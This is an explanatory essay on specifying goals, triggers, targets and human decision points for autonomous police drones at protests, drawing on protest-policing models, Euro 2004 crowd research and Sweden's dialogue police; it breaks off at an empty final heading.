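# Value specification for autonomous systems in crowd and protest policing

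## Models of protest policing and what a machine would have to be told

Protest policing covers marches, rallies, occupations and the disorder that sometimes comes with them. Police now use drones to film crowds, address them through loudspeakers and, in a few places, drop tear gas on them, and software does some of the flying and monitoring. Value specification means stating what such a system should try to achieve and what it may do in the process. Whoever writes the specification for a police drone has to take a position on what a protest is for and what the police are there to do, and people have long disagreed about both.

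A police drone carrying a camera, a loudspeaker and tear gas might hover over a square where twenty people are throwing stones at officers and 980 others are chanting, filming, looking for a friend or trying to leave. Giving the drone the goal of "public safety" would settle almost nothing, even though everyone could accept that goal, because both an empty square and a protest that runs its course while the stone-throwing dies down can count as safe. Such scenes are ordinary. *Clashes erupt in Albania's capital* (Cimili, 2026) describes a march of thousands in Tirana on 28 November 2026 that began peacefully before small masked groups broke away and smashed the windows of ministry buildings.

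### Four ways to police a protest

Sociologists sort the ways police have handled protest into a few models. The oldest is escalated force, in which police meet disorder with rising force and give little weight to protest rights or communication. It prevailed in the United States until the 1970s. Gillham, Edwards and Noakes (2013), in *Strategic Incapacitation and the Policing of Occupy Wall Street*, trace it to a belief within the state that protest was an illegitimate form of political expression. Police generally refused to meet organisers, whom this belief made illegitimate too. According to *Securitizing America* (Gillham, 2011), an earlier history of the same models, officers without that contact often misread what was happening and used more force as a result. They used much of that force in place of arrests, on violent and non-violent protesters alike.

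Negotiated management replaced escalated force during the 1970s and 1980s. Under this model, police agree terms with organisers, tolerate some disruption and use force only as a last resort. Soule and Davenport credit the change to widespread unrest and the press coverage of it, the Kerner Commission's report on the urban riots of 1967, and two Supreme Court rulings that protected heated political speech, *Brandenburg v. Ohio* and *Watts v. United States*. Police negotiated mainly through permits. An organiser who applied for one had to meet the police and settle the place, time and manner of the event, sometimes including who would be arrested during a symbolic act of civil disobedience. Gillham and colleagues point out that permits also benefited the police by giving them information about the protesters and keeping officers out of scandals over brutality.

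The arrangement depends on organisers who want to negotiate. Many protesters at the 1999 World Trade Organization meeting in Seattle did not, and the model failed publicly. Strategic incapacitation took shape between Seattle and the attacks of 11 September 2001, then spread quickly. Under this model, police sort protesters by expected threat and use surveillance, barriers and selective force to disable those they judge risky. The idea came from the "new penology" of the 1980s, a school of thought that gave up on reforming offenders and aimed to manage risk by confining or moving the people who posed it.

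Sorting protesters is the step that a computer could most easily take over. Gillham reports that police distinguish "contained" protesters from "transgressive" ones. Contained protesters are known to the police, use legal and conventional tactics, negotiate, and tend to be older. Transgressive protesters make more abstract demands, use unpredictable and often illegal tactics, do not negotiate, and tend to be younger. Several of these traits, such as age, do not show whether a person has been violent.

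Dialogue policing began in Sweden. After the 2001 European Union summit in Göteborg, where police opened fire on demonstrators and many people on both sides were hurt, a government committee urged better contact between police and political groups. According to *Sweden's approach to policing protests*, an article in the Royal Canadian Mounted Police's magazine, this led to a unit of dialogue officers in Stockholm. They talk with the crowd before, during and after an event to help it achieve its lawful aims and to prevent conflict. Beforehand, they discuss transport, first aid and meeting places. During the event, they stand where they can see the police as the demonstrators see them, and they can reach the commander quickly. Afterwards, they give both sides feedback.

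Dialogue policing overlaps with negotiated management, but differs in when the talking happens and with whom. A permit system works through an application made in advance, while a dialogue officer can start without any prior contact. The same article gives a Canadian example. Some fifty young people left a pride parade in Ottawa to tie ribbons to the fence of the Russian embassy, which police had a duty to protect. An officer found the organiser on the spot, and they agreed that the group would use the trees in the park next door instead.

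Protesters do not always accept such officers' stated purpose. England introduced protest liaison officers after the death of Ian Tomlinson at the London G20 protests of 2009. In *'That is not facilitating peaceful protest. That is dismantling the protest'*, Gilmore, Jackson and Monk (2019) studied anti-fracking protesters who had experienced both liaison and mass arrests, and who complained that the police were breaking up their protest rather than helping it take place.

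### The models compared

The usual comparison comes from McPhail, McCarthy and Schweingruber's 1997 working paper, *The Policing of Mass Demonstration in Contemporary Democracies*, though later researchers cite the version published in 1998. The paper compares escalated force with negotiated management on five dimensions: respect for protest rights, tolerance of disruption, communication, the use of arrests and the use of force. Gillham added strategic incapacitation and three more dimensions, which are the last three rows here.

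| Dimension | Escalated force | Negotiated management | Strategic incapacitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protest rights | Ignored | Stated top priority | Selective |
| Tolerance of disruption | Low | High | Selective |
| Communication | Low | High | Selective, one-way |
| Arrests | Frequent | Last resort | Selective, pre-emptive |
| Force | High | Last resort | Selective, less-lethal |
| Surveillance | Moderate | Low | Extensive, in real time |
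| Information sharing | Moderate | Low | Extensive, across agencies and with the media |
| Control of space | Local, after the fact | Local, in advance | Extensive, selective, in advance |

Gillham argues that strategic incapacitation is more than a mixture of negotiation for the "good" protesters and escalated force for the "bad" ones, because the last three rows describe something neither older model had. It could pass for such a mixture on the original five dimensions alone. A drone with a camera is most useful for the functions in those last three rows. A city that buys one gains a great deal of surveillance and some control of space, but no two-way communication unless someone also arranges for a person to talk and listen.

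Dialogue policing is most like negotiated management in its approach to rights, arrests and force. It differs from both of the other models in its communication, which is two-way and continues when a protest becomes disorderly.

The models don't divide into periods as neatly as the table suggests. Gillham and colleagues call strategic incapacitation an important but not exclusive repertoire, so a police force may use several of these models in a single week. In *Describing and Accounting for the Trends in US Protest Policing, 1960-1995*, Rafail, Soule and McCarthy complained that the claim that American policing softened after the 1960s had rested for years on rather loose observation, then tested it on 15,965 protests. For writing a specification, the dates matter less than the fact that each model has its own standard of success.

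Under escalated force, the day went well if the disorder stopped and the police held the ground. In the square, police would treat all thousand people as a single problem because twenty are throwing stones, and would use gas to solve it. Under negotiated management, the day went well if the event ran roughly as agreed and police hardly needed to arrest anyone. Some broken glass is acceptable, and police use force only against people who are clearly breaking the law, in proportion to the threat. Under strategic incapacitation, the day went well if the site stayed secure and risky people never got the chance to act, so the drone should have picked out the likely twenty before anyone threw a stone.

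Under dialogue policing, the day went well if the crowd got its message across and mostly kept its own order. Police Chief Magazine's *Protecting Democracy Preserving Order*, an account of the Swedish tactics, names this self-policing as the ultimate goal: peaceful participants isolate the agitators because violence would drown out their message. The Swedish officers' experience adds a practical warning. The RCMP article reports that a ringleader finds it hard to move a large crowd without "help" from the police, and that militants therefore try to provoke a charge. If so, the stones may be bait, and a drone that answers them with gas over the whole square has taken it. (Crowd psychologists have a theory of why this works, and the 2004 European football championship put it to a test.)

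### The five parts of a specification

A specification is the written or learned statement of a system's goal, trigger, target, permitted actions and decider. For the drone over the square, the five parts answer these questions:

- Goal: what state of the world counts as success? An empty square, no more injuries, and a finished rally are three different goals.
- Trigger: what has to happen before the system does anything? It could be one stone, ten stones in a minute, or a commander's order.
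- Target: whom or what does the action fall on? One thrower, the corner the throwers are standing in, or everybody.
- Permitted actions: what may the system do? Film, speak, follow, mark with dye, drop gas.
- Decider: who or what makes the choice each time?

Police policies already cover some of this for human officers. Stanford Law School's *First Amendment Activity and Crowd Management* (2025), a model policy for American departments, gives officers the goal of safeguarding protest rights and facilitating lawful assembly while keeping the peace. On the target, it requires them to separate lawful speech and assembly from the unlawful or violent acts of individuals or groups. On permitted actions, it asks for as little force as possible and minimal impact on whatever lawful activity remains. This is recognisably negotiated management. The trigger, though, is unlawful or violent acts "requiring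 intervention", and the policy's opening principles leave an officer to judge which acts those are. A human officer can make that judgement on the spot, but for a drone somebody must decide beforehand whether twenty stone-throwers in a crowd of a thousand require intervention, and whether the answer changes if the stones are falling short.

The same problem arises when there are two goals. The Policing Project's *Policing Protests to Protect Constitutional Rights and Public Safety* asks departments to state explicitly that police action at protests has two equal goals, upholding free-speech rights and protecting the public. This seems right as guidance to people, but as an instruction to a machine it doesn't specify how to trade one goal against the other, such as how many of the 980 may lose their protest to stop a given number of stones. Any system that acts in the square will make some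 such trade-off, even if nobody has specified it.

The same is true of every part the author leaves blank. The department buying the drone might, for example, specify only "assist officers in restoring order".

If nobody sets a trigger, the alert threshold stays at the manufacturer's setting. If nobody lists the permitted actions, the drone can use whatever it carries, including gas. If the software learned to recognise "disorder" from old footage, its goal comes from whoever labelled that footage, and a labeller who tagged every unpermitted march as disorder has unknowingly written a rule about permits. Who decides can also depend on a default chosen by a programmer. Suppose a screen asks an operator to approve each release of gas. If the drone holds off when the operator doesn't respond within ten seconds, a person decides, but if it goes ahead, the person has only a veto. Even an operator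 who answers every prompt may do so out of habit, since someone who has approved the last two hundred alerts will probably approve the next.

The worst case is a specification that doesn't say who the target is, because the weapon's effects then determine who is hit. Gas, for example, spreads. Gillham found that even when American police chose less-lethal weapons (weapons meant to be less likely to kill than a firearm) to hit selected protesters, the effects quite often spilled over onto bystanders and people complying with their permits. Force that falls on people in a crowd regardless of what each of them has done is indiscriminate, and a specification can call for it simply by leaving out the target.

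### Proxies

No sensor measures public safety, so a system works from a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what its owners want. The choice of proxy can undo a well-written goal. For example, a camera can count the people left in a square, and that count falls when a riot ends. But it also falls when a thousand people run from gas, even if some of them get hurt running. If a dialogue officer instead persuades twenty rioters to stop and the rally carries on for another two hours, the count shows no improvement.

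Two American cases show how easily a proxy can become part of a policing model. Days before a trade summit in 2003, Miami's city commission passed an ordinance at the request of the police. As Gillham describes it, the ordinance banned eight or more people from assembling in any public space for more than thirty minutes without an official permit. That rule could be coded almost as written, using a head count, a timer and a database lookup. In New York, around the time of the Occupy Wall Street protests of 2011, a $150 million security centre drew on more than 2,000 cameras in the financial district. Gillham and colleagues report that its software could, among other things, measure how long a group had stood still on a street corner and alert an analyst.

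In the two accounts, nobody connected a rule like Miami's to software like New York's, but the two would work together, and neither the rule nor the alert measures violence. Standing still in a group strongly suggests an assembly but is a poor sign of danger, since people do it at vigils, on pickets and in bus queues. The New York alert went to a human analyst, who could look at the picture and dismiss the alert. If it instead triggered a loudspeaker ordering people to move on, the city would have a policy of low tolerance for gatherings that no council had debated.

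### Rules, learned objectives and written policies

The five parts can be given to a machine in different ways. The simplest is a set of hand-written rules, such as "if the camera detects more than ten thrown objects in a minute, alert the commander" or "never release gas while people are blocking the exits". Anyone can read such rules, and a court or a council can argue about the number ten. But the rules cover only what their author thought of. They also rely on judgements they don't spell out. Image-recognition software trained on examples usually decides what counts as a "thrown object", and it may confuse a bottle with a hat from sixty metres up.

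To produce a learned objective, engineers give the system many past situations, along with what commanders did or how reviewers scored the result, instead of writing rules. Training then produces a function that imitates the decisions or predicts the scores. This function can pick up distinctions that rule-writers could not put into words, but it also picks up the policing model of whoever supplied the examples. If the examples come from a force that practised strategic incapacitation, the software may well learn that youth and the lack of a permit predict intervention, because in the records they did. That pattern would not appear as a written rule that someone could delete, and an outsider would have to find it by testing.

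A third option is to use a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Its operator could give it a plain-English policy like Stanford's and a description of the scene, then ask what the policy permits. The text stays public and anyone can amend it, which is an advantage over a learned objective. But how the model interprets difficult words like "minimizes" or "requiring intervention" depends on its training, so two models given the same policy could reach different answers about the twenty stone-throwers. The published policy would then be only part of the specification, and the rest would lie in how the model interprets it.

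### Who decides: degrees of autonomy

The word "autonomous" causes a lot of confusion in this field because manufacturers, campaigners and reporters apply it to different things. A remote-controlled system is operated at a distance by a person who decides each use of force. An autonomous system, once switched on, can select a target and act on it without a further human decision. A wide range of partly automated systems falls between the two, with software doing some of the work (flying, spotting, tracking, aiming) while a person decides whether to act.

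The question is easier to answer one task at a time. Ludwig (2026) reports in *First Came the Flock Cameras. Now Local Cops Want Autonomous Drones* that hundreds of American police departments have received waivers to fly surveillance drones that navigate with AI. These drones fly autonomously but use no force, so they count as partly automated under the definition above. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, also uses "autonomous" broadly in *Drones and Robots*, its guide to surveillance technology, which describes police robots and drones as "remote-controlled, and sometimes autonomous."

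Police have also combined a great deal of force with very little automation. In 2016, Dallas police became the first to kill a suspect with a robot, which they used to detonate explosives during a standoff with a sniper (Har and Lauer, 2022, *San Francisco police approved to deploy ‘killer robots’*). Officers made that decision, and it concerned one gunman, not a crowd.

As of early December 2026, news coverage had revealed no case of a machine deciding to use force at a protest. The most recent candidate is in Tirana. Sula (2026), in *À Tirana, des drones largueurs de gaz lacrymogène pour réprimer la contestation*, reports that Albanian police dropped tear gas on protesters from drones there for the first time. But UNN's *В Албании силовики применили дроны для сбрасывания гранат со слезоточивым газом* (2026), a Ukrainian agency story from 29 November, relied on videos circulating on social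 media and noted that no official had yet confirmed the drones' use.

The Albanian newspaper Gazeta Shqip obtained a photograph of a police drone that had come down. In *Teknologji izraelite për hedhjen e gazit lotsjellës ndaj protestuesve*, it reported that police had flown the drones without warning the crowd, and asked which protocol authorises dropping tear gas from the air on a crowd that includes peaceful protesters, journalists and passers-by. It did not report whether an operator or software released the gas. An operator with a remote control is much more likely, since such devices can be simple, but this is a guess because the police had not published the system's rules.

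A lack of press reports is weak evidence in any case, because police forces seldom announce which parts of a system run by themselves, and a bystander looking up at a drone cannot tell. Disclosure rules do not force police in the United States to reveal this either. Guariglia (2026), in *Lawmakers Must Act Now to Prevent Armed Police Drones*, written for EFF, found no substantial regulation of armed police drones there. In a follow-up that November, *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do*, Guariglia (2026) set out what a ban would have to contain. What existing law already forbids police to delegate is a separate question, which depends on legal tests for the use of force that were written with human officers in mind.

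## The 2004 European football championship: policing style and crowd violence

The Swedish officers' belief that militants try to provoke a police charge fits a theory of crowds that British psychologists developed from the 1980s onwards, largely by observing crowds in person. Much of their evidence comes from football. The Portuguese police planned security for the whole 2004 European championship around the psychologists' advice.

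### Why crowds turn violent

Two nineteenth-century explanations of crowd violence predict it poorly. Pearson and Stott (2022), in *A New Agenda for Football Crowd Management*, trace the first to the French writers Gabriel Tarde and Gustave Le Bon, who held that a person in a crowd becomes anonymous, stops reasoning and gives way to a violent group mind, but most crowds are peaceful. Other writers of the period thought violence broke out when criminals gathered in one place. Talk of football "hooligans" still relies on that idea, although known hooligans attend many matches where nobody fights.

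In April 1980, a riot broke out in the St Pauls district of Bristol. Steve Reicher, then a postgraduate at a nearby university, found that the rioters had chosen their targets, attacking the police but ignoring, or even defending, locally owned shops. He concluded that people in a crowd keep their identity but switch from thinking of themselves as individuals to thinking of themselves as members of a group, with shared ideas about who belongs and what members may do. Psychologists call this sense of membership a social identity.

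That explained what rioters do, but not how a riot starts. Reicher's student Clifford Stott studied the London demonstration of 31 March 1990, when about a quarter of a million people marched against the "poll tax", a new local tax. From this and similar cases, Reicher, Stott and John Drury built the elaborated social identity model, which explains escalation in steps:

1. A crowd holds several groups. Most of the 1990 marchers saw themselves as peaceful protesters and kept apart from the few who wanted a fight.
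2. The police treat the crowd as one danger. When some marchers sat down near Downing Street, the senior commander there took it as the first sign of a mob.
3. Force falls on bystanders. Officers cleared everyone from the area, and the crowd was so dense that this caused crushing.
4. The bystanders come to see the police as acting illegitimately. They now have a grievance in common with everyone around them, including the people who came to fight.
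5. The crowd unites. Those who fight now look like its defenders, and others feel strong enough together to resist.
6. The police see a hostile crowd, which confirms what they assumed in step 2. They send more officers, and the violence spreads.

The model accepts that some people come looking for trouble, and it explains why a group of twenty sometimes grows to several hundred and sometimes does not. Part of the explanation is who has influence within the crowd. If people think the police are behaving fairly, someone who tells a stone-thrower to stop can expect support from others, which is the self-policing that the Swedish police aim for. After an indiscriminate baton charge, the same person may still disapprove of the stone-throwing but no longer be able to stop it.

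### Two styles at Euro 2000

England's fans had a long record of rioting abroad, which made them a demanding test of any policing style. At the 2000 European championship, held in the Netherlands and Belgium, the Dutch police used what they called a low-profile approach. Pairs of officers in ordinary uniform walked among the fans and talked to them, while riot squads waited out of sight. Police in three Belgian cities used a high-profile approach, with about three times as many visible officers and rows of riot vehicles. Stott (2003), in *Police expectations and the control of English soccer fans at “Euro 2000”*, surveyed Belgian gendarmes and found evidence that they saw England fans as more or less uniformly dangerous.

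More than 15,000 England fans went to Eindhoven, in the Netherlands, for the match against Portugal. Over a hundred known hooligans were among them, but there was no disorder and police made only a few arrests. Days later in Charleroi, in Belgium, a small fight broke out in the main square before the match against Germany. Police almost immediately fired a water cannon across the entire crowd. Pearson and Stott report that television footage shows a sharp increase in missile-throwing after the first burst.

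The opponents differed as well as the policing, and a match against Germany was much more heated for England fans than one against Portugal. Otto Adang of the Dutch police academy and Christine Cuvelier therefore compared all the host cities. Adang (2012) explains in *International police co-operation around football matches* that teams of police officers and students trained for two days and then observed fans and police on match days. The teams saw about twice as much disorder under high-profile as under low-profile policing where the authorities had expected little trouble, but no significant difference where the authorities had expected more.

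*Football Banning Orders, Proportionality, and Public Order Policing* (Stott and Pearson, 2006) points out that in the riskier situations, deploying nearly three times as many officers brought no measurable benefit. Low-profile policing did not measurably reduce disorder in those situations either. The result is good evidence that a heavy police presence can make a calm crowd disorderly, but weaker evidence about how to police a crowd that was likely to be difficult anyway.

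### What the researchers advised

Between 2001 and 2003, the British Home Office paid Stott, Adang and their colleagues to observe the policing of English fans at 34 matches in nine European countries. When Manchester United was drawn against the Portuguese club Boavista, the researchers met commanders of the Polícia de Segurança Pública (PSP), the force that polices Portugal's cities. Some of the commanders had watched the Dutch police in 2000 and already wanted to copy them. Pearson and Stott say that the research helped these commanders persuade more doubtful superiors.

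The researchers summed up their advice in four words: educate, facilitate, communicate and differentiate. Police should learn what the fans lawfully want to do, help them do it, tell them that they are helping, and distinguish troublemakers from everyone else if they have to use force. The researchers also objected to the practice of giving each match a fixed risk rating in advance. They argued that risk rises and falls during the day, partly because of how police and fans treat each other, so officers should keep reassessing it on the spot.

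The PSP turned this into four levels of deployment:

- Level one: officers in ordinary uniform, with baseball caps and fluorescent tabards, spread out among the fans to help and observe them. Plain-clothes teams look for emerging problems.
- Level two: larger squads arrive, still in ordinary uniform but carrying helmets. They try to settle the matter by talking, or at most by pushing.
- Level three: these officers put on their helmets, draw batons and use more force.
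- Level four: riot units with shields and water cannon, until then deliberately out of sight, step in.

Once officers had dealt with a problem, they were meant to return to level one. They were to move up a level based on what people were doing at that moment, not on their reputation, and to target the people doing it.

A second force, the Guarda Nacional Republicana (GNR), polices rural areas and small towns. It made little use of the research and preferred visible riot squads. England played all its matches in cities policed by the PSP, but thousands of its fans stayed on the Algarve coast, many in the resort of Albufeira, which the GNR policed. This gave the researchers an unplanned comparison of two styles of policing within one tournament.

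### Lisbon and Albufeira

*Variability in the collective behaviour of England fans at Euro2004* (Stott, Adang and colleagues, 2006) describes three occasions when trouble could have spread in Lisbon's Rossio Square. On 12 June, the night before England's first match, 400 to 500 fans spilled into the road and blocked traffic. Officers formed a line and moved them back without violence, but missiles were thrown when police detained a few fans. A group of 15 to 30 fans then advanced on the police. Another fan ran in front of the group and shouted, "We're English, where's your pride?" The group stopped, and the police soon withdrew some officers.

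On 21 June, about 75 young Croatian fans entered the square, where at least 3,000 England fans had gathered. Some of the Croatians covered their faces and collected bottles, and a few England fans nearby discussed how to fight them. One England fan, who told a researcher that "we are all fucking hooligans", walked over to the police and asked them to move the Croatians before the others noticed. The Croatians left shortly afterwards.

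On 24 June, after Portugal had knocked England out of the tournament, about ten England fans attacked a Portuguese fan who was trying to take down their flag. A larger Portuguese group chased them into a café. Around thirty officers surrounded the café, facing outwards with their batons sheathed, protecting the England fans inside. Police in unmarked cars then escorted the England fans away. Ten minutes later, some of them arrived at another café, where they sat quietly while other England fans sang with the Portuguese.

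In Albufeira, by contrast, police told a bar to close in the early hours of 15 June, according to its doorman. The closure put customers out on a road where cars were still passing, and a series of clashes with GNR riot squads followed. Police arrested and charged 14 people that night, 12 of them England fans, by the researchers' count. DW's *Fans, not Hooligans the Story of Portugal* reports 33 arrests, which may include people police later released.

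The researchers were present on the second night. About twenty fans attacked a bar with chairs and tables, and the GNR charged them. Most of the other England fans moved away, and several criticised the attackers. Officers then hit some of these fans too. One man had just called the attackers "fucking idiots" when an officer knocked him down with a baton. After someone threw a plastic chair, the GNR charged the whole crowd. The street later calmed, but just before 3 a.m. about twenty officers walked up to a junction and began hitting the fans standing there. Many of the fans shouted and threw things as they scattered.

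Fans in Albufeira, like those in Lisbon, complained aloud about the people who were fighting. But nobody in Albufeira tried to stop them, and the only person the researchers heard urging others to act was shouting at them to stand and fight the GNR. This is the paper's best evidence for the model because it shows the point at which ordinary fans lost their influence.

### What the figures measure

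Four observers from Stott and Adang's team attended each match and usually recorded the numbers and behaviour of fans and police every fifteen minutes, according to the UK Data Service's *Crowd Dynamics, Policing and Hooliganism at Euro 2004*. Pearson and Stott report 1,896 samples from 14 matches. Uniformed police were visible in just over half of the samples, and observers saw disorder in less than 1%, compared with 10% at Euro 2000.

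The police presence was also much lighter. Scientific American's *Taming the Madness of Crowds* reports seven officers near every hundred fans during high-risk matches, compared with one for every two fans in 2000.

The team also surveyed fans. Before the tournament, some England fans said they expected the police to be nervous, and one thought a song in a pub might be enough to make officers draw their batons. Afterwards, fans described the PSP as helpful and mostly in the background. One fan admired how officers dealt with people kicking footballs around the square. The officers waited until a ball came to them, put it in the car and took it away. *Tackling football hooliganism* (Stott, Adang and colleagues, 2008) combined the measurements with a questionnaire survey of England fans and attributed the absence of disorder "in large part" to the style of policing.

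Arrests of England fans fell from 965 in 2000 to 53 in 2004. This is the most quoted result but the least informative, because an arrest is a police action. Stott and Pearson report that only 30 of the 965 were hooligans known to the police, and that the authorities charged just one of them with an offence. In one incident, Belgian police fired gas into a bar and arrested everyone who came out. Scientific American compares "nearly 1,000" English arrests in 2000 with a single arrest for violence in 2004, but Stott and Pearson describe that case as the only England fan the PSP charged with a violent offence. A comparison of charges that leaves out Albufeira would give roughly one in each year.

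The observers' figures are better evidence because the observers recorded disorder whether or not anyone was arrested. But they took their samples at tournament venues, and Albufeira hosted no matches. The 1% therefore describes the cities that followed the researchers' advice and probably leaves out the worst violence of the tournament.

### Could something else explain it?

British ministers credited travel bans with producing a largely trouble-free tournament, according to The Independent's *Record 2,600 football hooligans get game bans*. A court could issue a "football banning order" that made a person surrender their passport before a tournament, and since 2000 it had been able to do so without a criminal conviction. When the tournament began, 2,253 people were under such orders, according to the parliamentary record *HL Deb 30 June 2004 vol 663 c33WA* (Hansard, 2004).

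Stott and Pearson give several replies. Riots broke out in Albufeira even though the bans were in force. In Lisbon, people who wanted trouble tried to start it but failed. Most of those arrested in 2000 had no record as hooligans, so a ban on known hooligans could not have kept them at home. Bans were also not new. Adang reports that the authorities had already stopped around 500 banned people from travelling to Euro 2000.

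These replies work well for the comparison between Lisbon and Albufeira, because the bans covered fans going to both, but less well for the comparison with 2000. Far more people were under bans in 2004, and removing even a few determined instigators might prevent the small fights from which riots grow. Stott and Pearson accept this, and add that bans may also make the host police less nervous. Some of the fall from 10% to 1% could be due to the bans, but nobody has worked out how much.

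The fans may also have changed. David Swift, the senior British officer advising the Portuguese police, told The Independent (2004) that the tournament seemed to be attracting "a different breed of fan". Pearson and Stott answer that police intelligence and their own observations indicated that hundreds of hooligans from various countries attended. In Albufeira, an official named Pereira said in Portugal Resident's *We had to act* (2004) that those involved in the violence there were not average English tourists. If so, Albufeira may simply have drawn a rougher crowd.

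Stott and colleagues say they have no evidence of such a difference and no reason to assume one. That is a weak argument, since people who choose a strip of late-night bars may well differ from those who choose a square in the capital. A few of their interviews are more useful. Two fans who had come from Albufeira to Lisbon said they respected the PSP and blamed the GNR for the trouble. At least some people had therefore been in both places and felt differently about the police in each, although we can infer little from this about the men who attacked the bar.

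The effects of place, time and alcohol are harder to separate from those of policing. The Albufeira riots happened after midnight in a street of bars, while the Lisbon incidents took place in a large open square, two of them before midnight and one in the afternoon. Many fans in Lisbon were drunk too, so drink alone did not produce a riot. Pearson and Stott make a similar argument about the 1998 World Cup, when England fans rioted in Marseille but not at their next match in Toulouse, where largely the same people drank about as much beer. But no local gangs attacked the fans in Toulouse, so policing was again only one of the differences.

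The Albufeira case is better evidence of how violence grows than of how it begins. The GNR charged on the second night after fans had attacked a bar, so the violence initially prompted the police action, and any police force would probably have used some force at that point. What followed is a more useful test of the model, because the police hit people who were leaving or complaining about the attackers, and the fighting spread.

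The researchers assessed a plan they had helped to write. Times Higher Education described Stott as both an adviser to the Portuguese police and the person doing the fieldwork. Several crucial details, such as what the fans near the Croatians were discussing, come from the team's own field notes, and four of the team's eight student observers attended Portugal's national police academy. To reduce the risk of bias, the researchers relied where they could on two or more independent sources, including video, and said when they had only one. They also admit that their data from Lisbon are more complete, and that following the same fans through the tournament would have given firmer evidence of a change in identity.

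### Later evidence

The European Union and UEFA, which runs the championship, responded quickly to the results by adding the researchers' principles to their guidance for international matches. According to the N8 Research Partnership, national guidance in the UK also includes the model.

Later studies mostly agree with the 2004 findings. *Study identifies best approach to policing football matches* (2011) describes three years of observing Cardiff City fans, who had a history of hooliganism. The researchers, led by Stott, found that dialogue and facilitation could reduce disorder where police had relied on deterrence and force. *Enabling an evidence based approach to policing football in the UK* similarly reports that police misjudged the risk, sent too many officers and may have made disorder more likely. After England fans fought police and locals in Marseille in 2016, an analysis in *The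 Psychologist* blamed the same "old school" tactics that the researchers had seen there in 1998.

All of this research is observational, and Stott took part in much of it. A research group that has spent thirty years on one theory may be more likely to notice cases that fit it. English fans' behaviour has also improved over a longer period, which makes it harder to tell how much the policing in 2004 contributed. No England fans were arrested at the 2012 championship in Poland and Ukraine, according to *Policing Football 'Hooliganism'* (Stott, 2014). At the 2024 championship in Germany, 77 were arrested, according to *UKFPU reports 'successful' overseas operation as 77 England fans arrested* (Jacques, 2024).

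The claim that indiscriminate force spreads violence has fairly good support. The evidence comes from several riots in different countries, and the sequence of events in Albufeira is hard to explain by travel bans or beer. The claim that low-profile policing caused most of the improvement between 2000 and 2004 is plausible but much less certain.

### A forecast that affects its own outcome

A forecast of crowd violence can change how the crowd behaves if the police act on it. Suppose that software watching the square with twenty stone-throwers puts the chance of a riot at 70%. The police gas the whole square, and two hundred people start fighting. The system's log now contains a correct prediction, but no evidence of whether there would have been a riot without the gas.

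If engineers train the next version on that log, it will learn that such crowds are dangerous, even though part of the danger came from the gas. Conversely, if officers talk to the crowd and the stone-throwing stops, the log will contain a false alarm, and the next version may treat such crowds as harmless even without the officers. Stott and Reicher warned human police about the same problem in 1998, in a passage that Pearson and Stott reprint: "a fear of hooligans may produce the very conditions where they gain influence".

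To avoid this, the system needs a separate forecast for each action the police might take, such as gassing the square, arresting the twenty or sending officers in to talk. In the notation of causal inference, the statistical study of cause and effect, each forecast is P(violence | scene, do(action)), the chance of violence in that scene if the police choose a particular action, rather than P(violence | scene), the chance of violence given only what the camera sees.

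Those numbers are hard to get from old records. Police tend to use force on crowds they already fear, so the records mix the effect of the force with the effect of whatever made the police afraid. Comparing Albufeira and Lisbon has the same problem. Violence is also rare. The Euro 2004 observers recorded disorder in under 1% of 1,896 samples, or fewer than nineteen times, which is far too few to teach software how different police actions change the outcome.

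The software would also miss whatever people tell an officer in person. The scene on 21 June would have looked from above like the start of a fight, with masked men collecting bottles and England fans preparing to meet them. Predicting a fight would have been reasonable, but none broke out, probably because a fan could walk a few metres to an officer in a baseball cap and ask for help.

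## Sweden's dialogue police and the evidence from political protests

Policing methods that worked with football fans in Lisbon in 2004 might fail at a political demonstration. Most fans want to watch a match, which police can help them do, but protesters sometimes want to do what police have orders to prevent, such as getting into a summit or stopping a train. Swedish police have relied on dialogue at political protests since the early 2000s. Researchers elsewhere have compared police use of force with protest violence across thousands of events.

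### From Gothenburg to the dialogue police

The idea of talking to protesters predates the riots at the European Union summit in Gothenburg (Göteborg) in June 2001. Adang's chapter on the summit, in *Managing collective violence around public events*, is titled "the dialogue that failed". After the summit, police negotiators took on the job of talking to protesters in Stockholm. According to the RCMP article, they concluded that demonstrators would keep choosing aggressive methods as long as these served them better, so the police had to make lawful protest the more rewarding choice.

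Some officers thought that talking to demonstrators showed weakness, and saw colleagues who explained the demonstrators' point of view as traitors. Activists suspected a trick. Some politicians objected too, because a show of force spared them from dealing with the protest's cause. According to the article, acceptance of dialogue policing grew because commanders and demonstrators both found that they were more likely to get what they wanted when dialogue officers were there.

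The officers work within a wider doctrine called Special Police Tactics. Stefan Holgersson, then of the Stockholm police, and the criminologist Johannes Knutsson describe it in a chapter of Madensen and Knutsson's *Preventing Crowd Violence*. Squads travel in protected vehicles, which they also use to steer or block a march. Commanders try to see each move as the demonstrators would, including what a helmet, a cap or a parked van signals to them.

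### An afternoon in Stockholm

On 4 August 2012, the day of Stockholm's Pride parade, anti-Islam groups from several countries rallied in Norra Bantorget, a square in the city centre. Observers from GODIAC, a European Union project on dialogue at protests, watched the police, and GODIAC's *Recommendations for policing political manifestations in Europe* (2013) gives their account.

About 450 officers policed the day's events, including 12 dialogue officers in six teams. Each team was responsible for particular people, such as the rally's organisers, the chairman of the Muslim community, or counter-protesters from one region. Officers from Gothenburg dealt with activists from Gothenburg, and Danish officers with Danes. The Swedish teams wore fluorescent vests marked "DIALOG POLIS". Their head stayed in constant contact with the operational commander and passed on decisions by phone and text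 message.

- 11:00: Police tape off the square and guard it in pairs and small groups.
- From midday: Counter-protesters gather at the north-eastern corner and set up a loudspeaker truck. Only one of their groups has a permit, but police make room for the others too.
- 13:38: A black bloc, a group of activists dressed alike in black, joins a crowd of 200 to 250.
- 14:08: People in the crowd throw fireworks, and one hits an officer. Police surround a group that includes the black bloc and push it towards a park.
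- 14:30: Police enter the park from both ends and make at least two arrests.
- 15:10: The rally begins, with about 100 people present, perhaps half of them journalists. When two counter-protesters start heckling near the stage, a plain-clothes officer and a football liaison officer lead them away.
- 16:20: The rally ends. Officers clear the counter-protesters at the southern end by walking towards them, talking and gesturing, and nobody resists.

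The rally took place, its opponents voiced their opposition, and there was little violence. But the dialogue officers appear only once in the observers' timeline, among reinforcements that also included horses and dogs. It is hard to tell from this whether dialogue limited the violence or whether 450 officers would have done so without it.

### What the evaluations can show

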